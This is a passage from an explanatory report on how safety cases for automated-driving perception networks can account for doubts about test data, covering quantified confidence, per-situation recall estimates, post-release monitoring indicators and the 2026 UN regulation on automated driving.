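| 0.0008 | 2,440 | 95.6% |
| 0.02 | 98 | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 86.5% |

An assessor who chooses 0.2 treats a test with 2,440 cones as if it had only eight. Part of the drop in expected recall comes from the base rate of one half, which is also a choice.

The developer benefits from a low value, so an independent assessor should set it and give reasons that others can check. Those reasons could come from label audits and from measurements of how much the training and test streets overlap. If an audit finds a definite error, developers should correct the recall itself. They can add uncertainty for errors whose size or direction they don't know.

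Herd and Burton's 2024 paper goes further towards a rule for how doubts about the data should limit a safety claim. They trained a network to classify German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test data, a recall of 98%. Accounting only for the number of signs, the 95% interval for the true recall is 95.6% to 99.1%. They then discount the result by multiplying belief and disbelief by the trust in a supporting piece of evidence and moving the rest into uncertainty.

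The first adjustment is for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy. It widens the recall interval to 94.0–99.4%, and Herd and Burton recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. The second adjustment is for coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). The lower limit falls to 91% if the dataset contains 99% of the listed combinations of conditions, and to 70% if it contains 90%.

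Both discounts are open to question. Poor calibration may lead a network to misclassify signs, but the recall already includes those errors. The right discount for missing combinations depends on how common they are and how badly the network handles them. If the missing 10% occur in one drive out of 10,000, the discount is probably too large for an estimate of overall recall, and if they make up half of all driving, it may be too small. Herd and Burton themselves call for empirical studies of how well the resulting distributions reflect the actual statistical uncertainty.

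Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) formalise defeaters in subjective logic, so that a doubt about one claim changes the belief, disbelief and uncertainty in the claims that depend on it. This lets an engineer record a partial doubt, whereas a defeater in a purely qualitative argument either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Critics object that calculating confidence in a safety argument makes guesses look like measurements. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, write that they know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

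Graydon and Holloway also constructed examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, where methods for calculating overall confidence give implausible answers. In one, 19 of 20 supporting claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, yet most methods still give a high overall value. For instance, the average of 19 claims at 99% and one at 20% is 95%. A safety case with 19 well-supported claims could therefore get a high overall value even if its labels were almost worthless. In another example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

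Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic of the argument before they calculate anything. No assessor would accept a claim with 20% confidence as true, so the argument would fail before any averaging. They add that words can mislead too, as when different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they concede that numbers contributed to the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

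One of their own examples illustrates the danger. In it, a software test's oracle, the reference used to decide whether an output is correct, may be faulty, just as a set of labels may be. They calculate that an incorrect system has a 33.07% chance of passing, or 13.33% if engineers first require a specification that is easy to derive good tests from. However, their stated inputs give an incorrect system at most a 30% chance of passing, even with a faulty oracle, so 33.07% cannot be right. Recalculating from those inputs gives about 14% without the requirement and 8% with it.

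The error doesn't affect Bloomfield and Rushby's main point, since a better oracle still reduces the number of incorrect systems that pass. They also describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and treat the relationships between the values as more important than the values themselves. That supports using the numbers to compare options, but does little to justify using them to show that a system has met a threshold.

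Assessors can reduce the problem by estimating the chance of a flaw as a range. If that range is 10% to 30% in the Bayesian example, confidence after a pass is between 75% and 87%. Both figures are below 95%, so the assessors can reject a claim of 95% confidence without agreeing on the exact chance of a flaw.

### Separate estimates for each situation

Developers can replace part of a general doubt about the data with measurements. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately for each one. It then weights the results by how often each situation occurs. If the software is unsure which situation applies, it splits the observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the software estimates an 80% probability that it is raining, a miss counts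 as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

They tested the method on a YOLOv12 detector, using the validation images of BDD100K. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
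| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled result does not show the poor performance in fog. Only 22 people were in fog at dawn or dusk, so the 95% confidence interval for recall in those conditions is wide, from about 8% to 45%, but it is still well below 65%. This is good evidence of a weakness if the 22 cases are independent, which they may not be, because several of these people could appear in the same image.

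When Herd and colleagues recombine the situations, recall is still 65.3%, but the uncertainty is 21 times as high as in the pooled result. By the formula for uncertainty, a sample of about 1,150 people, rather than 24,650, would give this value. The uncertainty is higher because some situations include few people and because it is unclear how often each situation occurs.

The recall stays the same because the weights come from the same images as the test results. If those images contain too little fog, the combined estimate also underweights fog. To support the premise about proportions, developers would have to take the weights from records of operation, as in ordinary reweighting. The method better supports the premise about untested inputs, because it shows where there is too little data to make a claim.

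The calculation leaves out some doubts. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the combined estimate omits situations nobody listed. They also treat all misses alike, although missing a nearby, fully visible person is more serious than missing a distant one.

Wrong weather tags can distort the results too. When Herd and colleagues deliberately tagged some clear-day results as fog at dawn, even a small share of wrong tags visibly raised the estimated recall in fog. The effect was moderate in a situation with more data.

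### Which remedy supports which premise

A second kind of evidence helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the flaws of the first. Recordings from another city and season can support the premises about proportions and untested inputs, but they add little support for the premise about labels if the same annotators label them by the same method. Reference measurements from a drone or from people in known positions support the premise about labels even if they come from a single street, though they are then poor evidence about proportions.

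A narrower ODD reduces what the developers have to show, because the test data have to match fewer conditions and the same number of tests covers a smaller input space. In the CUBICS example, excluding fog at dawn and dusk would remove only 17 of the 8,549 misses and hardly change the overall recall. But the developers would no longer need to make a claim about conditions in which they have tested the system on only 22 people. They would instead have to show that the vehicle recognises such fog and stops driving itself in time. The labels for the remaining conditions would be no more reliable.

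Developers can also limit the claim to outputs in which the network is confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes measures for systems that have a safe backup strategy for uncertain cases, so only confident errors are dangerous. But if developers estimate the rate of confident errors from the original test set, all the doubts about that set still apply to the estimate.

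Monitoring after release provides inputs from the actual operating distribution, including some that nobody tested. It therefore directly supports the premise about proportions and can reveal changes in traffic. Developers can start earlier by running a component in shadow mode, in which it processes live sensor data but does not influence the vehicle. Monitoring alone does not solve the problem of labels, because the vehicle's records may not show a pedestrian it failed to detect. Developers need another sensor, a later view of the same person or human review to find such misses.

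UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to link monitoring to the safety case. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and a violation is evidence against a particular claim. Lagging indicators record outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

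Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a leading indicator to update confidence in the cone detector. They divide a simulated drive into windows of ten frames. A frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Windows without violations gradually increase belief in the detector's performance, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. The researchers deliberately made this penalty larger than an ordinary Bayesian update would give, so that operators react quickly.

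The indicator is much weaker than the claim it is meant to check. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, so confidence in the claim would grow even though recall had fallen from 96% to 60%. Confidence would also grow on a road with no cones, because frames without cones count as successes. Developers could correct both faults by counting individual cones, as the original test did.

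The method also depends on knowing where the cones are, which is easy in a simulator but not on the road. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that successive windows are independent, an assumption they plan to remove in later work. Until then, the method could greatly overstate the evidence from a long drive past one set of roadworks.

### What standards and regulations require of test data

ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about the data than the other documents, but its definition of representativeness doesn't limit how far the data's distribution may differ from what the vehicle meets in operation. Developers have to choose a measure of that difference and a limit on it, and defend both.

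UL 4600 focuses more on the argument. According to Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, an argument is valid under the standard if evidence supports every claim and is itself based on factual, objective data. A test on mislabelled images would not meet this condition, but someone still has to decide how thoroughly to audit the labels before treating them as factual.

The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 makes such judgements part of vehicle approval. It is number 185 and covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria and that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor and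 report on performance after release.

More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on global rules for self-driving cars and approved them unanimously, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A vehicle produced in one of these countries can then be sold in the others without further checks, so one authority's judgement of the test data can affect many countries. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition. An official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

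The UN rules require virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case, and monitoring after release, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs about a March 2026 meeting, the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

This approach suits perception components because a fixed public test would become less reliable as developers tuned their systems to it. But the approval authority must decide whether a manufacturer's doubts about its data are small enough, which is difficult, and two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The working group that prepared the rules has already listed the requirements for safety cases and monitoring among the provisions to amend or improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.
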